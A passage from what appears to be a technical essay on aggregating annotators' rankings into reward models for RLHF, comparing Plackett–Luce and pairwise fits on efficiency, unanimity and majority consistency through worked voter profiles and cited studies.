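| Adjacent | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.06 | a, b, c, d |

The first four rows give four different orders here, though on data from a PL model they would all converge to the same rewards. Two voters rank a first and one ranks it last, so the result depends on how much that last place counts. Position-1 breaking ignores it and puts a first. Adding the second place brings a level with b, and adding the third puts b ahead. Khetan and Oh's weights push a down to third, below c, because they give full weight to d's win over a in the last two places. Khetan and Oh chose those weights to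 reduce statistical error, which is all they affect under the PL model. When voters disagree as they do here, the choice of weights also determines whether the majority's favourite comes first or third.

Adjacent breaking is the only inconsistent breaking in the table and also the only one that reproduces the majority ranking, but it does so by luck. If four voters rank a–c–b and three rank c–b–a, adjacent breaking puts c narrowly ahead of a, although a majority ranks a first. Still, the example in the table shows that we can infer little from consistency under PL about how a breaking treats majorities, because consistency describes how the estimate behaves when there is a true set of rewards to find.

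There is some evidence of the same divergence in real rankings. Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared their full-breaking estimates with the PL fit on simulated PL data and on the survey of ten kinds of sushi. On the simulated data, the two were about equally close to the true weights. On the sushi data, where the reference was the PL fit to all 5,000 rankings, the full-breaking estimates did worse. The researchers say these estimates cannot be expected to converge to the reference, because PL describes the sushi rankings poorly. This choice of reference favours the PL fit, so the comparison does not show which estimate is better, but it does suggest that the two converge to different weights.

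This also limits what Han and Xu's result can justify. The full breaking and the full-ranking PL fit have the same target when the PL model holds, but they are different rules on a fixed profile of disagreeing voters, as the earlier two-voter profiles showed.

A developer with many rankings of the same responses could easily test the PL model by fitting rewards separately with the position-1 and full breakings. If the two sets of rewards differ by more than sampling error, the PL model is wrong for these voters, and the choice of breaking is partly a choice between plurality and Borda.

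### How many votes a long list gets

When annotators rank different numbers of responses, rank-breaking also determines how much weight each annotator gets. If every pair counts equally, an annotator who ranks nine responses contributes 36 pairs and has six times the influence of one who ranks four and contributes 6.

The InstructGPT lists ranged over exactly these lengths. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the model, reports that OpenAI first tried shuffling all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could appear in K − 1 separate updates. OpenAI instead processed all the pairs from one prompt together and divided their loss by K(K − 1)/2, the number of pairs. The paper reports that this improved validation accuracy and took less computation, since the model had to process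 each response only once. The division also gives every list the same total weight, though the paper does not discuss this as a matter of fairness between annotators. Equal weight matters because any two annotators agreed only about 73% of the time.

Suppose the reward model can learn only a bonus for formal replies, and every list contains one formal reply among casual ones. Two annotators each rank four replies and put the formal one first. A third ranks nine and puts the formal one last. Only pairs that include the formal reply affect the bonus.

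| Each pair's loss divided by | Wins for formal | Losses for formal | Fitted chance that formal beats casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all pairs equal) | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| K(K − 1)/2 (InstructGPT) | 1 | 0.22 | 82% |
| K − 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |

When all pairs have equal weight, the one annotator with the long list outvotes the other two, and the bonus is negative. InstructGPT's division reverses this, but it favors the two annotators with shorter lists by more than one vote per annotator would. Each reply appears in K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/K. The formal reply therefore accounts for half the weight of a list of four but only two ninths of the weight of a list of nine. Dividing by K − 1 instead would reproduce the two-to-one split among the annotators in this example, but it would again give long lists more total weight.

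The right divisor depends on the purpose. If the annotators share one standard and differ only by noise, a longer list contains more information about that standard and should count for more. If each list is a vote, that argument fails, because ranking more responses does not give a person a greater claim on the outcome. The same question arises when a developer sums the PL loss over whole lists, since a list of nine responses contributes eight uncertain picks and a list of four contributes three.

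## What analyses of K-wise feedback prove

In this literature, "K-wise feedback" means feedback on K responses to one prompt, usually a full ranking. Producing a ranking takes an annotator some effort, and the usual argument for fitting the whole ranking is that it should need fewer rankings to reach a given accuracy. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for reward learning, comparing the full-ranking PL fit with the pairwise fit.

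### One true reward and two ways to estimate it

In their setting, a data collector samples a prompt and K responses, and an annotator ranks the responses. Rewards are linear, with r(y) = ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩, where φ(y) is a fixed vector of d features for response y. Every ranking is a random draw from the PL model with rewards given by a single true parameter vector θ*.

Zhu and colleagues study two ways of estimating θ* from n ranked lists. One fits the PL model to the full rankings, and the other fits a pairwise model to all K(K − 1)/2 pairs in each list.

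Their measure of error concerns differences in reward. Let Δ be the estimated parameter vector minus θ*. For two responses y and y′ in the same list, the fit gets the difference in reward wrong by ⟨Δ, φ(y) − φ(y′)⟩. Square this, average it over all pairs in all lists, add λ‖Δ‖² for some chosen λ > 0, and take the square root. If we call the result E, the theorems state that each of these bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

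- PL fit: E ≤ C · √( K⁴(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ), with γ = exp(−4LB).
- Pairwise fit: E ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ), with γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB)).

Here C is a constant, L is the maximum length of a feature vector, and B is the maximum length of θ*, so no reward exceeds LB in absolute value. The factor γ is needed because when one response nearly always beats another, further comparisons reveal little about the difference between their rewards. The terms with λ account for directions in feature space that the data do not cover, and λ can be zero if the data cover all directions.

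For a fixed K, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so both fits converge to θ*. This agrees with the earlier result that the full breaking is consistent when the PL model holds. But the PL bound has an extra factor of K⁴ under the root, so it grows in proportion to K². All else equal, the bound for lists of nine is about five times the bound for lists of four, although the longer lists contain more information. Zhu and colleagues think their analysis of the PL fit is loose here. They treat K as a small constant, citing advice not to ask people to rank more than seven options.

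Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, object that earlier guarantees for K-wise feedback, including this one, do not improve with longer lists and can even get worse. They prove a bound that does improve, in a setting where the algorithm chooses which responses to show. If it shows K responses in each of T rounds, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most about d/√(KT), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than about d/(K√T). Most earlier upper bounds, including the two discussed above, grow exponentially with the size of the true parameter vector, but theirs does not.

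### How much the PL fit saves

We cannot tell from an upper bound which fit is better, so Zhu and colleagues also compare the variances as n grows. Both estimates become normally distributed around θ*. The covariance matrix of the PL fit is I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information in one ranking. The covariance matrix of the pairwise fit is H⁻¹ E[GGᵀ] H⁻¹/n, where G is the gradient from all the pairs in one list and H is the expected curvature of that list's pairwise loss.

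The pairs in a list are not independent, because a response that the annotator happens to overrate wins several pairs at once. The pairwise fit nevertheless weights each comparison as if it were new evidence. If the pairs were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal H and the formula would reduce to H⁻¹/n. When the PL model is true, classical theory, which Zhu and colleagues trace to Godambe (1960), implies that the pairwise fit cannot have lower variance than maximum likelihood.

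The theorem does not give the size of the saving, but we can work it out when all the true rewards are equal. In the PL fit, a pick among m equally good responses contributes 1 − 1/m to the total information, so a full ranking contributes K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). The mean squared error in the reward differences is 2d/n divided by the full ranking's contribution. For the pairwise fit, the formula above gives an error of 8(K + 1)/(3K(K − 1)) times d/n.

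| K | Squared error of PL fit, × d/n | Squared error of pairwise fit, × d/n | Extra lists the pairwise fit needs | K⁴ in the PL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | none | 16 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 6% | 256 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 14% | 6,561 |

When rewards are equal, the pairwise fit needs less than a third more lists than the full Plackett–Luce fit to estimate reward gaps equally well, however long the lists are. For K = 3, it needs 4% more for every gap. If the three responses instead have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it needs about 9% more for the gap between the lower two, but less than 1% more for the gap between the top two.

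List length affects the squared error much more than the choice of fit does. Lengthening the list from four responses to nine cuts the error by about two thirds under either fit, while the K⁴ factor in the PL bound rises 26-fold. The worst-case bound is therefore a poor guide to how the PL fit's error changes as lists get longer.

Longer lists help much less if annotators name only their favourite instead of ranking the items. The same calculation then gives a squared error of 2K/(K − 1) times d/n, which never falls below half its value for pairs. Two papers prove related results for algorithms that choose which items to compare. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that when annotators report only the winner, finding a nearly best item takes about as many queries with large sets as with pairs, but that recording the top few places reduces the number. *Active Ranking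 with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows that larger sets also give little benefit under winner-only feedback when the goal is a full ranking.

Zhu and colleagues checked their prediction in a simulation. They drew the features and θ* from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, set K to 4 and then 9, and generated between 10 and 500 samples. Their results, reported only as curves, show that both errors fall as the number of samples grows. The PL fit has the smaller error, and the gap is wider at K = 9 than at K = 4. This matches the pattern in the calculation above. Since the simulated rankings came from a PL model, the experiment confirms the theory under its own assumptions without testing them.

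A small average error does not guarantee a good policy. The fit can badly overrate a response that is rare in the data with little effect on the average error, and a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward may then pick it. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which the ordinary fit leads to an expected loss of at least 0.1 in true reward, however much data there is. Their remedy is pessimism. The developer considers every parameter vector within the error bound, values each policy by the lowest mean reward that any of these vectors gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided that the data cover the best policy's responses well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why developers penalise drift from the starting model. But pessimism discounts responses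 only for lack of data, so it does not help a minority whose preferences are well represented in the data and still lose.

### Fewer queries, if annotators contradict themselves

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) derives a different saving from K-wise feedback. Its learning algorithm explores an environment and requests a comparison from a human evaluator only when the reward is uncertain. To estimate the reward of a new trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), the evaluator compares it with a fixed reference m times, and the algorithm averages the answers.

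With K-wise queries, the algorithm can put K/2 copies of the new trajectory and K/2 copies of the reference into one list. Under the PL model, comparisons with no item in common are independent, because each item gets its own Gumbel noise. A single ranking therefore gives K/2 independent comparisons, which reduces the number of queries by a factor of about min(K, m).

Wang and colleagues warn that this gain "might be an artifact of the PL model". They doubt that one person would rank several copies of the same two items independently, and they call for models of K-wise comparison that suit RLHF better.

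A small example supports the warning. Suppose A beats B with probability 70%, and an evaluator ranks four copies of each. If we match the copies into four A–B pairs, all four comparisons agree in only 0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴ ≈ 25% of lists under the PL model. In the other 75%, the evaluator prefers A in at least one pair and B in at least one other, although the pairs are identical. A real person would probably notice the duplicates and give the same answer each time.

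Now suppose the 70% comes from firm disagreement between people rather than uncertainty within each person. Each ranking then gives one person's view, and repeating the items adds nothing. An analyst who counted each list as four independent comparisons would report standard errors half as large as they should be. A similar problem arises in real annotation tasks when a list contains near-duplicates or many responses that differ in the same way. If a voter firmly prefers short answers, a list of four short and four long answers mostly repeats that one preference.

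### The theorems assume away disagreement

All these results assume that the rankings come from one true reward. Under that assumption, the PL fit and the pairwise fit converge to the same rewards and differ only in how noisy their estimates are in a finite sample, so it makes sense to ask which is more efficient.

When voters disagree, there may be no θ* that generates their rankings. Each fit still converges as the number of voters grows, if a finite maximum exists. The PL fit converges to the rewards that maximize the average log-probability of the population's whole rankings, while the pairwise fit does the same for its pairwise comparisons. The theorems don't imply that these rewards are the same, or that either set gives the order we would want from a vote.

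When a large population is split evenly between the rankings a–b–c and c–b–a, the PL fit favours b and the pairwise fit ties all three, as in the earlier two-voter example. Sampling more voters brings each fit closer to its result for the whole population, so the difference between them remains.

Even the result about variance can reverse. If we draw n voters at random from this population, the variance of the estimated gap between a and c is about 11.7/n under the PL fit and 7.1/n under the pairwise fit. The efficiency theorem does not apply, because no PL model produces only these two rankings. (This doesn't make the pairwise fit better at ordering a and c, since both fits favour whichever of the two has more supporters in the sample.)

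So we think efficiency is a weak reason for choosing between the fits when annotators hold different values. In the equal-rewards case, the more efficient fit needs at most a quarter fewer lists, and a developer can make up for that by collecting more data. Collecting more data does not remove a difference between the two limits.

When there is no true reward, Wang and colleagues replace the optimal policy with a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. This is the maximal lottery of social choice theory. Zhu and colleagues' theorems include no such alternative goal, so a developer who applies them to a population with divided preferences has to choose one.

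### Tests on data that may not fit the model

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, provide a test in which the PL model is sometimes false. They argue that assuming a ground truth may be "fundamentally flawed" where people have legitimate differences of opinion, for example in AI alignment. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, instead splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both, and picks the rule whose two rankings disagree least.

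To see how this works when there is a ground truth, Berker and colleagues generated 50 elections from each of two models, with 100 voters and 100 alternatives per election. Each voter ranked ten alternatives, and each alternative appeared in ten rankings. One model was PL, with a reward difference of 0.5 between neighbours in the true order. The other was the Mallows model, in which each pair reversed from the true ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.4.

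For each election, they applied PL maximum likelihood, the Kemeny rule, Borda, plurality and several other scoring rules. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, which is the maximum likelihood estimate under the Mallows model. They randomly split the voters in half ten times and measured how much the rankings from the two halves disagreed. They also measured the distance between the true ranking and the ranking from all the voters.

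The PL fit did best on both measures on the PL data, while the Kemeny rule did best on both on the Mallows data. The advantage of PL maximum likelihood therefore depends on the PL model being right, even when a single true ranking exists and all the disagreement is noise. The PL data were also quite easy. With these rewards, a voter correctly orders two alternatives ten places apart more than 99% of the time, so the simulation is very different from the divided populations that concern us here.

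Berker and colleagues also used real rankings from two rounds of peer review for the ALMA radio telescope, with 1,635 proposals in one and 1,729 in the other. Each reviewer ranked ten proposals, and each proposal had ten reviewers. When the reviewers were split into halves, the rankings from the two halves agreed about equally well under PL maximum likelihood, Borda and an optimised scoring rule. They agreed notably less under the Kemeny rule, though the researchers gave it only 15 minutes per split and used the best ranking it had found by then.

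This is some evidence that the PL fit and Borda are similarly stable on real disagreement, but two stable rules can still produce different rankings. A stable rule also doesn't necessarily respect majorities. The exact Kemeny rule always returns the majority ranking when there is one, yet it could do worse on this test than a rule that reliably overrides narrow majorities.

The most direct comparison of the two fits comes from robotics. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked sets of three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. The researchers trained one group of reward models on the whole rankings with the PL loss and another on all the pairs with the BT loss. Both groups used the same procedure and number of queries, but each run collected its own rankings. Each run lasted 100,000 steps and used four rankings in each of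 182 training rounds. The researchers repeated every configuration with five random seeds and tested each final policy on 20 episodes. The mean success rates were:

| Task | Images per ranking | PL loss | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Drawer Open | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Drawer Open | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Door Close | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Door Close | 4 | 48% | 52% |
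| Door Close | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Button Press | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Button Press | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Button Press | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Splitting had the higher mean in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54% over all nine, against 52% for the PL loss. The standard errors ranged from about 3 to 22 percentage points. Only the last row had a p-value below 0.05 in a paired t-test (p = 0.045), and that value rose to 0.405 after a Holm correction for the nine tests. The researchers cautiously read that row as a sign that keeping the whole ranking helps with longer lists. We would not put much weight on it, because the gap is largely due to the pairwise result, which fell from 45% with four images to 7% with five, and nothing similar happened in the other two tasks.

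On Drawer Open, with only one ranking of three images per round, the PL loss reached 49% and splitting reached 55%. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

None of this contradicts Zhu and colleagues. In the equal-rewards calculation, the PL fit needs only about 4% to 8% fewer lists for sets of three to five, and five seeds were too few to detect an effect that small in a robot's success rate. The gain from longer lists should have been easier to see, but a baseline that used the same number of queries and labelled one pair per query reached 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks. Errors in the model's rankings, or the many steps between the reward and the policy, may have hidden the benefit. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also reports that Lee and colleagues, whose theory favours long lists, found that splitting the rankings into pairs worked better in practice than the PL loss and took less computation.

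The robotics experiment also has only one voter. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied every ranking, using the same description of each task throughout, so any inconsistency came from its errors and not from a conflict of values. The success rates measure how well each loss works with a noisy judge, but don't show how it would order responses if voters disagreed.

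## Unanimous preferences when every response has its own reward

Suppose many voters disagree about most responses but all rank a above b. The pairwise fit orders responses by Borda score, and a wins more comparisons than b, so a gets the higher reward. This argument doesn't apply to the full-ranking PL fit. Durand, Pascual and Spanjaard (2022) remark in *A Non-Utilitarian Discrete Choice Model for Preference Aggregation* that sorting candidates by utilities fitted in this way matches no well-identified voting rule. We therefore have to prove Pareto optimality (PO), which here means that a gets a higher reward than b, directly from the likelihood.

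### A proof for complete rankings

The proof uses three premises:

- Rewards are free, so the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero for each response separately.
- Every voter ranks every response.
- The likelihood has a finite maximum.

Under these premises, the earlier maximum condition, n / w(a) = S(a), holds for every response a. Here S(a) is the sum of 1/W over all voters and all picks up to and including a, where W is the total weight of the responses still available at that pick.

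For example, a voter who ranks a third and b fifth contributes the terms for picks 1 to 3 to S(a) and the terms for picks 1 to 5 to S(b). The first three terms are the same in both sums because W depends only on the voter and the pick, so S(b) gets two extra terms, both positive. If every voter ranks a above b, each voter contributes at least one extra positive term to S(b), so S(a) < S(b). Hence n / w(a) < n / w(b), and a has the larger weight. The full-ranking PL fit therefore satisfies PO.

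The first premise matters most because the argument fails with linear rewards, which give one condition per parameter rather than one per response.

We can drop the third premise if the developer adds a small penalty, λ times the sum of the squared rewards. The condition becomes w(a)·S(a) + 2λr(a) = n. If r(a) were no higher than r(b), the left side would be smaller for a than for b, but it must equal n for both. So the penalised fit satisfies PO on every profile, including those where some response comes first in every ranking.

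Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, use PL to rank AI models, with test questions as the voters. They say its merits include anonymity (all voters count equally) and independence from irrelevant alternatives, which they credit to Luce. Independence holds for the model's choice probabilities, but not for the fitted order. In the earlier two-voter profile, a–b–c and c–b–a, the fit puts b ahead of a, with weights of 0.41 and 0.29. Deleting c from both rankings leaves a and b tied. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, a rule for three or more alternatives that accepts every profile and satisfies both PO and independence must follow a single voter. The penalised PL fit satisfies PO and treats all voters alike, so it cannot satisfy independence.

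### Why the pairwise theorem mentions third responses

Noothigattu and colleagues prove their Pareto theorem for datasets of pairwise comparisons, in which some pairs may appear often and others never. They first consider requiring a to get at least b's reward whenever a has beaten b and b has never beaten a. They reject this condition because of the following example. Suppose a has beaten b 100 times, b has beaten c once, and c has beaten a once. The condition would require r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c) ≥ r(a), so all three rewards would be equal despite a's 100 wins over b. The BT fit instead puts a about 2.3 above c and c about 2.3 above b, which agrees with the 100 comparisons and contradicts the two single ones.

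The theorem requires a stronger condition. Response a must win more of its direct comparisons with b than it loses, and for every other response x, a must have beaten x more often than b has, and x must have beaten a less often than it has beaten b. Under these conditions, every maximum of the likelihood has r(a) ≥ r(b). This holds for any model in which the chance of winning is a strictly increasing function of the reward difference, including the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which has normal noise.

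The proof is the swap argument sketched earlier. If the fit had r(b) > r(a), exchanging the two rewards would raise the likelihood, for these reasons:

1. Comparisons that involve neither a nor b keep their probabilities.
2. In the direct comparisons, a's wins become more probable and b's wins less so. There are more of a's wins, so this part of the log-likelihood rises.
3. Against a third response x, the higher reward now belongs to a, which has more wins over x and fewer losses to it. This part rises too.

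Without the clauses about x, the third step could fail. If b had many wins over x and a had few, the swap could raise the loss on comparisons with x by more than it lowered the loss on direct comparisons between a and b.

The clauses are sufficient but stricter than necessary. Noothigattu and colleagues motivate them by the case where all agents prefer a to b, but complete rankings may then satisfy them only with equality. If no voter ranks x between a and b, then a and b have the same record against x, and the theorem as stated does not cover this case. The proof still works because the direct comparisons alone increase the total.

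A NeurIPS reviewer of Noothigattu and colleagues' paper objected that the clauses compare raw counts. In the reviewer's example, a won 99 of 100 comparisons with x, while b won 10,000 of 100,000. The condition fails because 99 is less than 10,000, although the fit would clearly favour a. The reviewer suggested using ratios or differences instead.

Win rates alone would not be enough, however. Suppose x beats y in 90% of a very large number of comparisons. Let a and b each win about 90% of their comparisons with x and about 90% with y, with a's win rate slightly higher than b's against each. If a is compared with y 100 times and with x 10 times, and b is compared with x 100 times and with y 10 times, then b gets the higher reward because most of its wins are against x, the stronger response. A few direct wins for a over b would not change this.

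The swap argument is simpler for complete rankings under PL than for pairs. The probability of a ranking is the product of all the weights divided by the product of the total weights of the responses still available at each pick. When every voter ranks a above b but b has the larger weight, exchanging their weights leaves the first product unchanged. It changes only the totals that contain b without a, which are those after a is picked, while b is still available. These totals shrink because b now has the smaller weight, so every voter's ranking becomes more probable. The argument requires no condition on third responses, because each ranking already compares a and b with the same set of others.

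### Ten voters who see only some of the responses

We now remove the second premise. Ten voters have the following preferences over four responses:

- Eight rank c–a–b–d.
- One ranks d–c–a–b.
- One ranks a–b–d–c.

All ten put a above b. Suppose the developer shows each voter only the pairs {a, c}, {c, d} and {d, b}. Response c beats a by 9 to 1, c beats d by 8 to 2, and b beats d by 9 to 1. These pairs form a chain with no cycle. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that when a response has met only one other, and each has won at least once, the fitted gap between them equals the observed log-odds. Applying this along the chain gives

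r(b) − r(a) = (r(b) − r(d)) − (r(c) − r(d)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = ln 9 − ln 4 + ln 9 ≈ 3.0.

The fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks *b* well above *a*, with a 95% chance that *b* beats *a*, although every voter prefers *a* to *b*. Plackett–Luce gives the same result because it reduces to Bradley–Terry for pairs.

The developer would see no sign of a problem in the quality of the fit, because the model reproduces all three contests exactly. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, up to a constant and a scale factor, the BT loss is an average over pairs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and the fitted preference, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Here the divergence is zero for the three pairs that voters saw, and the pair {a, b} has no weight.

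Longer lists do not necessarily help. Suppose each voter ranks {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}, and every voter puts a in the same place in the first list as b in the second. By symmetry, both fits give a and b equal rewards, which still does not satisfy PO. The reward for a is higher than the reward for b only when voters rank all four responses together. The PL weights are then about 0.27 for a, 0.07 for b, 0.65 for c and 0.01 for d.

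| What each voter sees | r(a) − r(b), pairwise fit | r(a) − r(b), PL fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs {a, c}, {c, d}, {d, b} | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Lists {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} | 0 | 0 |
| All four responses | +1.4 | +1.4 |

The two columns agree to one decimal place, while the gap moves by more than four units from the first row to the last.

The PO failures in the first two rows come from the choice of comparisons, not from the likelihood. Every voter ranks a and b next to each other, so swapping them in all ten rankings changes only their relative order and produces a population that unanimously prefers b. That population would give the same answers on the three pairs and the same rankings of the two three-response lists. In either case, the two populations produce identical data but PO requires different results for them, so no method can satisfy PO for both.

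In an intermediate case, the error does come from the likelihood. Suppose two of the ten voters also compare a with b directly, and both choose a. The direct comparisons are now unanimous for a, but the fit still gives b the higher reward, by about 0.3, because thirty indirect comparisons outweigh two direct ones. If a third voter also chooses a over b, a moves ahead by about 0.2. If all ten do, it leads by about 1.6.

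### What has to be shown together

By the swap argument, both fits are also safe if, whenever a voter ranks a list containing a but not b, the same voter also ranks that list with a replaced by b, and vice versa. The two lists have the same other members and the voter prefers a to b, so b ranks no higher in its list than a does in the other. If b had the larger weight, exchanging the two weights would make this pair of rankings more probable or leave their probability unchanged. Given a unique finite maximum, a's reward is therefore at least as high as b's, and strictly higher if at least one list contains both responses.

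The three-response lists in the example meet the first part of this condition, but they give a tie because they never contain a and b together. The chain of pairs does not meet the condition at all, because voters compare a with c but never b with c. The condition is the same for BT and PL, so with free rewards, a developer who wants to protect unanimous preferences has more reason to worry about which responses appear together than about which likelihood to use.

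In practice, complete rankings of a shared set of responses are uncommon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that typical RLHF datasets consist of pairs, and Halpern and colleagues likewise describe the data as a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of evaluators. Ge and colleagues say that they assume complete rankings for clarity and that this is not a fundamental limitation of their approach, but the guarantee of PO with free rewards requires the assumption.

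How much this matters depends on how the developer collects the data. If only one annotator ranks a prompt's responses, in a single list, every pairwise preference is unanimous. Both fits, with a small penalty, then reproduce that annotator's order, so PO holds trivially and the fit has no preferences to combine across annotators within the prompt. If several annotators rank the same four responses, the proof above applies.

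The fitted rewards can violate a unanimous preference when a developer samples many responses to one prompt and gives different annotators different pairs or short lists from the pool. If the developer draws the lists at random, independently of the annotator and with every set of K responses equally likely, the condition holds on average, so with enough data both fits respect unanimity. Selective pairing can break the condition, for instance if the developer compares each new response only with the current favourite. A developer who needs to know how people rank two particular responses should show both to the same annotators, often enough that the indirect comparisons do not outweigh the direct ones.

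## Majorities: the two fits fail on different profiles

With free rewards and complete rankings, both fits respect unanimous preferences, but neither always follows the majority. The pairwise fit orders responses by Borda score, which can contradict a majority preference. Fitting whole rankings corrects this on some profiles and makes it worse on others.

### Three profiles of 25 voters

| Profile | Rankings | Majority ranking |
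|---|---|---|
| A | 17 voters x–y–z, 8 voters y–z–x | x–y–z |
| B | 15 voters z–y–x, 10 voters x–z–y | z–y–x |
| C | 15 voters x–y–z, 10 voters y–z–x | x–y–z |

The majority preferences form a ranking in each profile, so PMC determines the whole order. Profile C is the red, green and blue example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, with each of their voters replaced by five.

We only need to count wins to find the pairwise fit's ranking. In A, x has 34, y has 33 and z has 8, so the fit returns the majority ranking, with x ahead of y by a single win. In B, z has 40, x has 20 and y has 15. In C, y has 35, x has 30 and z has 10.

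To find the full-ranking PL fit, we have to solve the maximum condition in Hunter's form, which leaves out last places. Let s be the share of voters who rank x–y–z in A or C, and let X, Y and Z be the weights of the three responses, scaled to sum to 1.

All voters have x in play at the first pick, when the total weight is 1. The y–z–x voters still have it in play at the second pick, when y has gone and the total is 1 − Y. Only the share s picks x before the final stage, so

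s/X = 1 + (1 − s)/(1 − Y).

All voters pick y by the second stage, and the x–y–z voters do so after x has gone. Hence

1/Y = 1 + s/(1 − X).

The second equation gives Y = (1 − X)/(1 − X + s). Substituting this into the first leaves a quadratic:

(1 − s)X² − (1 + s − s²)X + s² = 0.

In profile A, s is 0.68 and the equation is 0.32X² − 1.2176X + 0.4624 = 0. Its only root below 1 is X ≈ 0.428, so Y is about 0.457 and Z is about 0.115. In profile C, s is 0.6, and the weights of X, Y and Z are 0.324, 0.530 and 0.146.

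The same equation covers profile B if we swap the names y and z. Then 10 voters rank x–y–z and 15 rank y–z–x, so s is 0.4. The solution is X ≈ 0.138 and Y ≈ 0.683. Swapping the names back gives z 0.683, y 0.179 and x 0.138.

| Profile | Majority ranking | Pairwise fit | Full-ranking PL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x–y–z | x 0.47, y 0.44, z 0.09 | y 0.457, x 0.428, z 0.115 |
| B | z–y–x | z 0.67, x 0.19, y 0.14 | z 0.683, y 0.179, x 0.138 |
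| C | x–y–z | y 0.51, x 0.38, z 0.11 | y 0.530, x 0.324, z 0.146 |

On A only the PL fit violates PMC, on B only the pairwise fit does, and on C both do.

Some of these failures matter more for training than others. In A and C, a fit gives y the highest reward although 68% of voters in A and 60% in C rank x first, so it also violates majority consistency. If later training strongly favours high rewards, the model will mostly produce y. In B, both fits put the majority's favourite first, and the pairwise fit misorders only the other two. We therefore consider the PL fit's failure on A more serious than the pairwise fit's failure on B, although the weights of x and y are close in A.

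### How large a majority has to be

In the pattern of A and C, x gets 2s wins per voter and y gets 2 − s, so the pairwise fit agrees with the majority when s exceeds two thirds. For the PL fit, setting X equal to Y in the two equations gives X³ − X² − 2X + 1 = 0, so X is about 0.445 and the threshold, s = X(2 − X), is about 0.692.

In the pattern of B, let t be the share of voters who rank z–y–x. Response y wins an average of t comparisons per voter and x wins 2(1 − t), so the pairwise threshold is again two thirds. The PL fit gives x and y equal weights when t = (√7 − 1)/3, or about 0.549.

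| Pattern | Pairwise fit follows the majority above | PL fit follows the majority above | Voters needed out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C: the minority puts the majority's favourite last | 0.667 | 0.692 | 17 pairwise, 18 PL |
| B: the minority's favourite is the majority's last choice | 0.667 | 0.549 | 17 pairwise, 14 PL |

(In B the minority ranks the majority's favourite second, which is why z is safe in both fits.)

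So the PL fit is slightly worse than the pairwise fit in one pattern and much better in the other. In the first pattern, the longer the list, the larger a majority must be to get its favourite ranked first. Suppose a share s ranks four responses a–b–c–d and the rest rank them b–c–d–a. The pairwise fit ranks response a first only if s exceeds 0.75, and the PL fit only if s exceeds about 0.785. With m responses, the pairwise threshold is (m − 1)/m, so with nine responses even an 88% majority cannot get its favourite ranked first.

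### Reading the rankings from the bottom

Profile B is profile C with every ranking reversed. One might expect the fitted order to reverse too, since the voters have only swapped good and bad.

The pairwise fit does reverse its order when every ranking is reversed. The reversal swaps the counts n(a, b) and n(b, a), so changing the sign of every reward gives the same likelihood as before. The fitted order is y–x–z on C and z–x–y on B.

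The PL fit returns y–x–z on C but z–y–x on B, so x is in the middle of the first order and at the bottom of the second. The fit lacks the symmetry because the PL model builds a ranking from the top, and building it from the bottom gives a different model when there are three or more responses.

*Choosing to Rank* (2018) covers both constructions. In repeated selection, the voter picks the best remaining response at each stage, and in repeated elimination, the voter removes the worst. Both turn a model of single choices into a probability distribution over rankings, so a developer can fit either by maximum likelihood. With the usual softmax choice probabilities, repeated selection is the PL model, and repeated elimination is the same formula applied to the reversed list, with weights that measure how bad each response is.

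Fitting repeated elimination to profile C amounts to fitting PL to B, which gives z the highest weight for badness and x the lowest. The order from best to worst is therefore x–y–z, the majority ranking. So in C, y comes first if the developer reads the 25 rankings from the top, but x comes first if they are read from the bottom. Repeated elimination also returns the majority ranking on A, but it fails on B, because its thresholds are those of the PL fit with the two patterns exchanged.

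This shows that the PL order depends on an assumption about how people compose a ranking. Few developers will have checked whether their annotators start by choosing the best response or by discarding the worst. We do not take the result as a reason to prefer elimination.

### Why last places weigh so heavily

In profile A, x has 8 last places and y has none. In profile B, x has 15 last places and y has 10. In both profiles, the PL fit ranks x below y and the pairwise fit ranks x above y. This suggests that the PL fit penalises last places more than the pairwise fit does, and we can derive the size of the penalty when the rewards are nearly equal.

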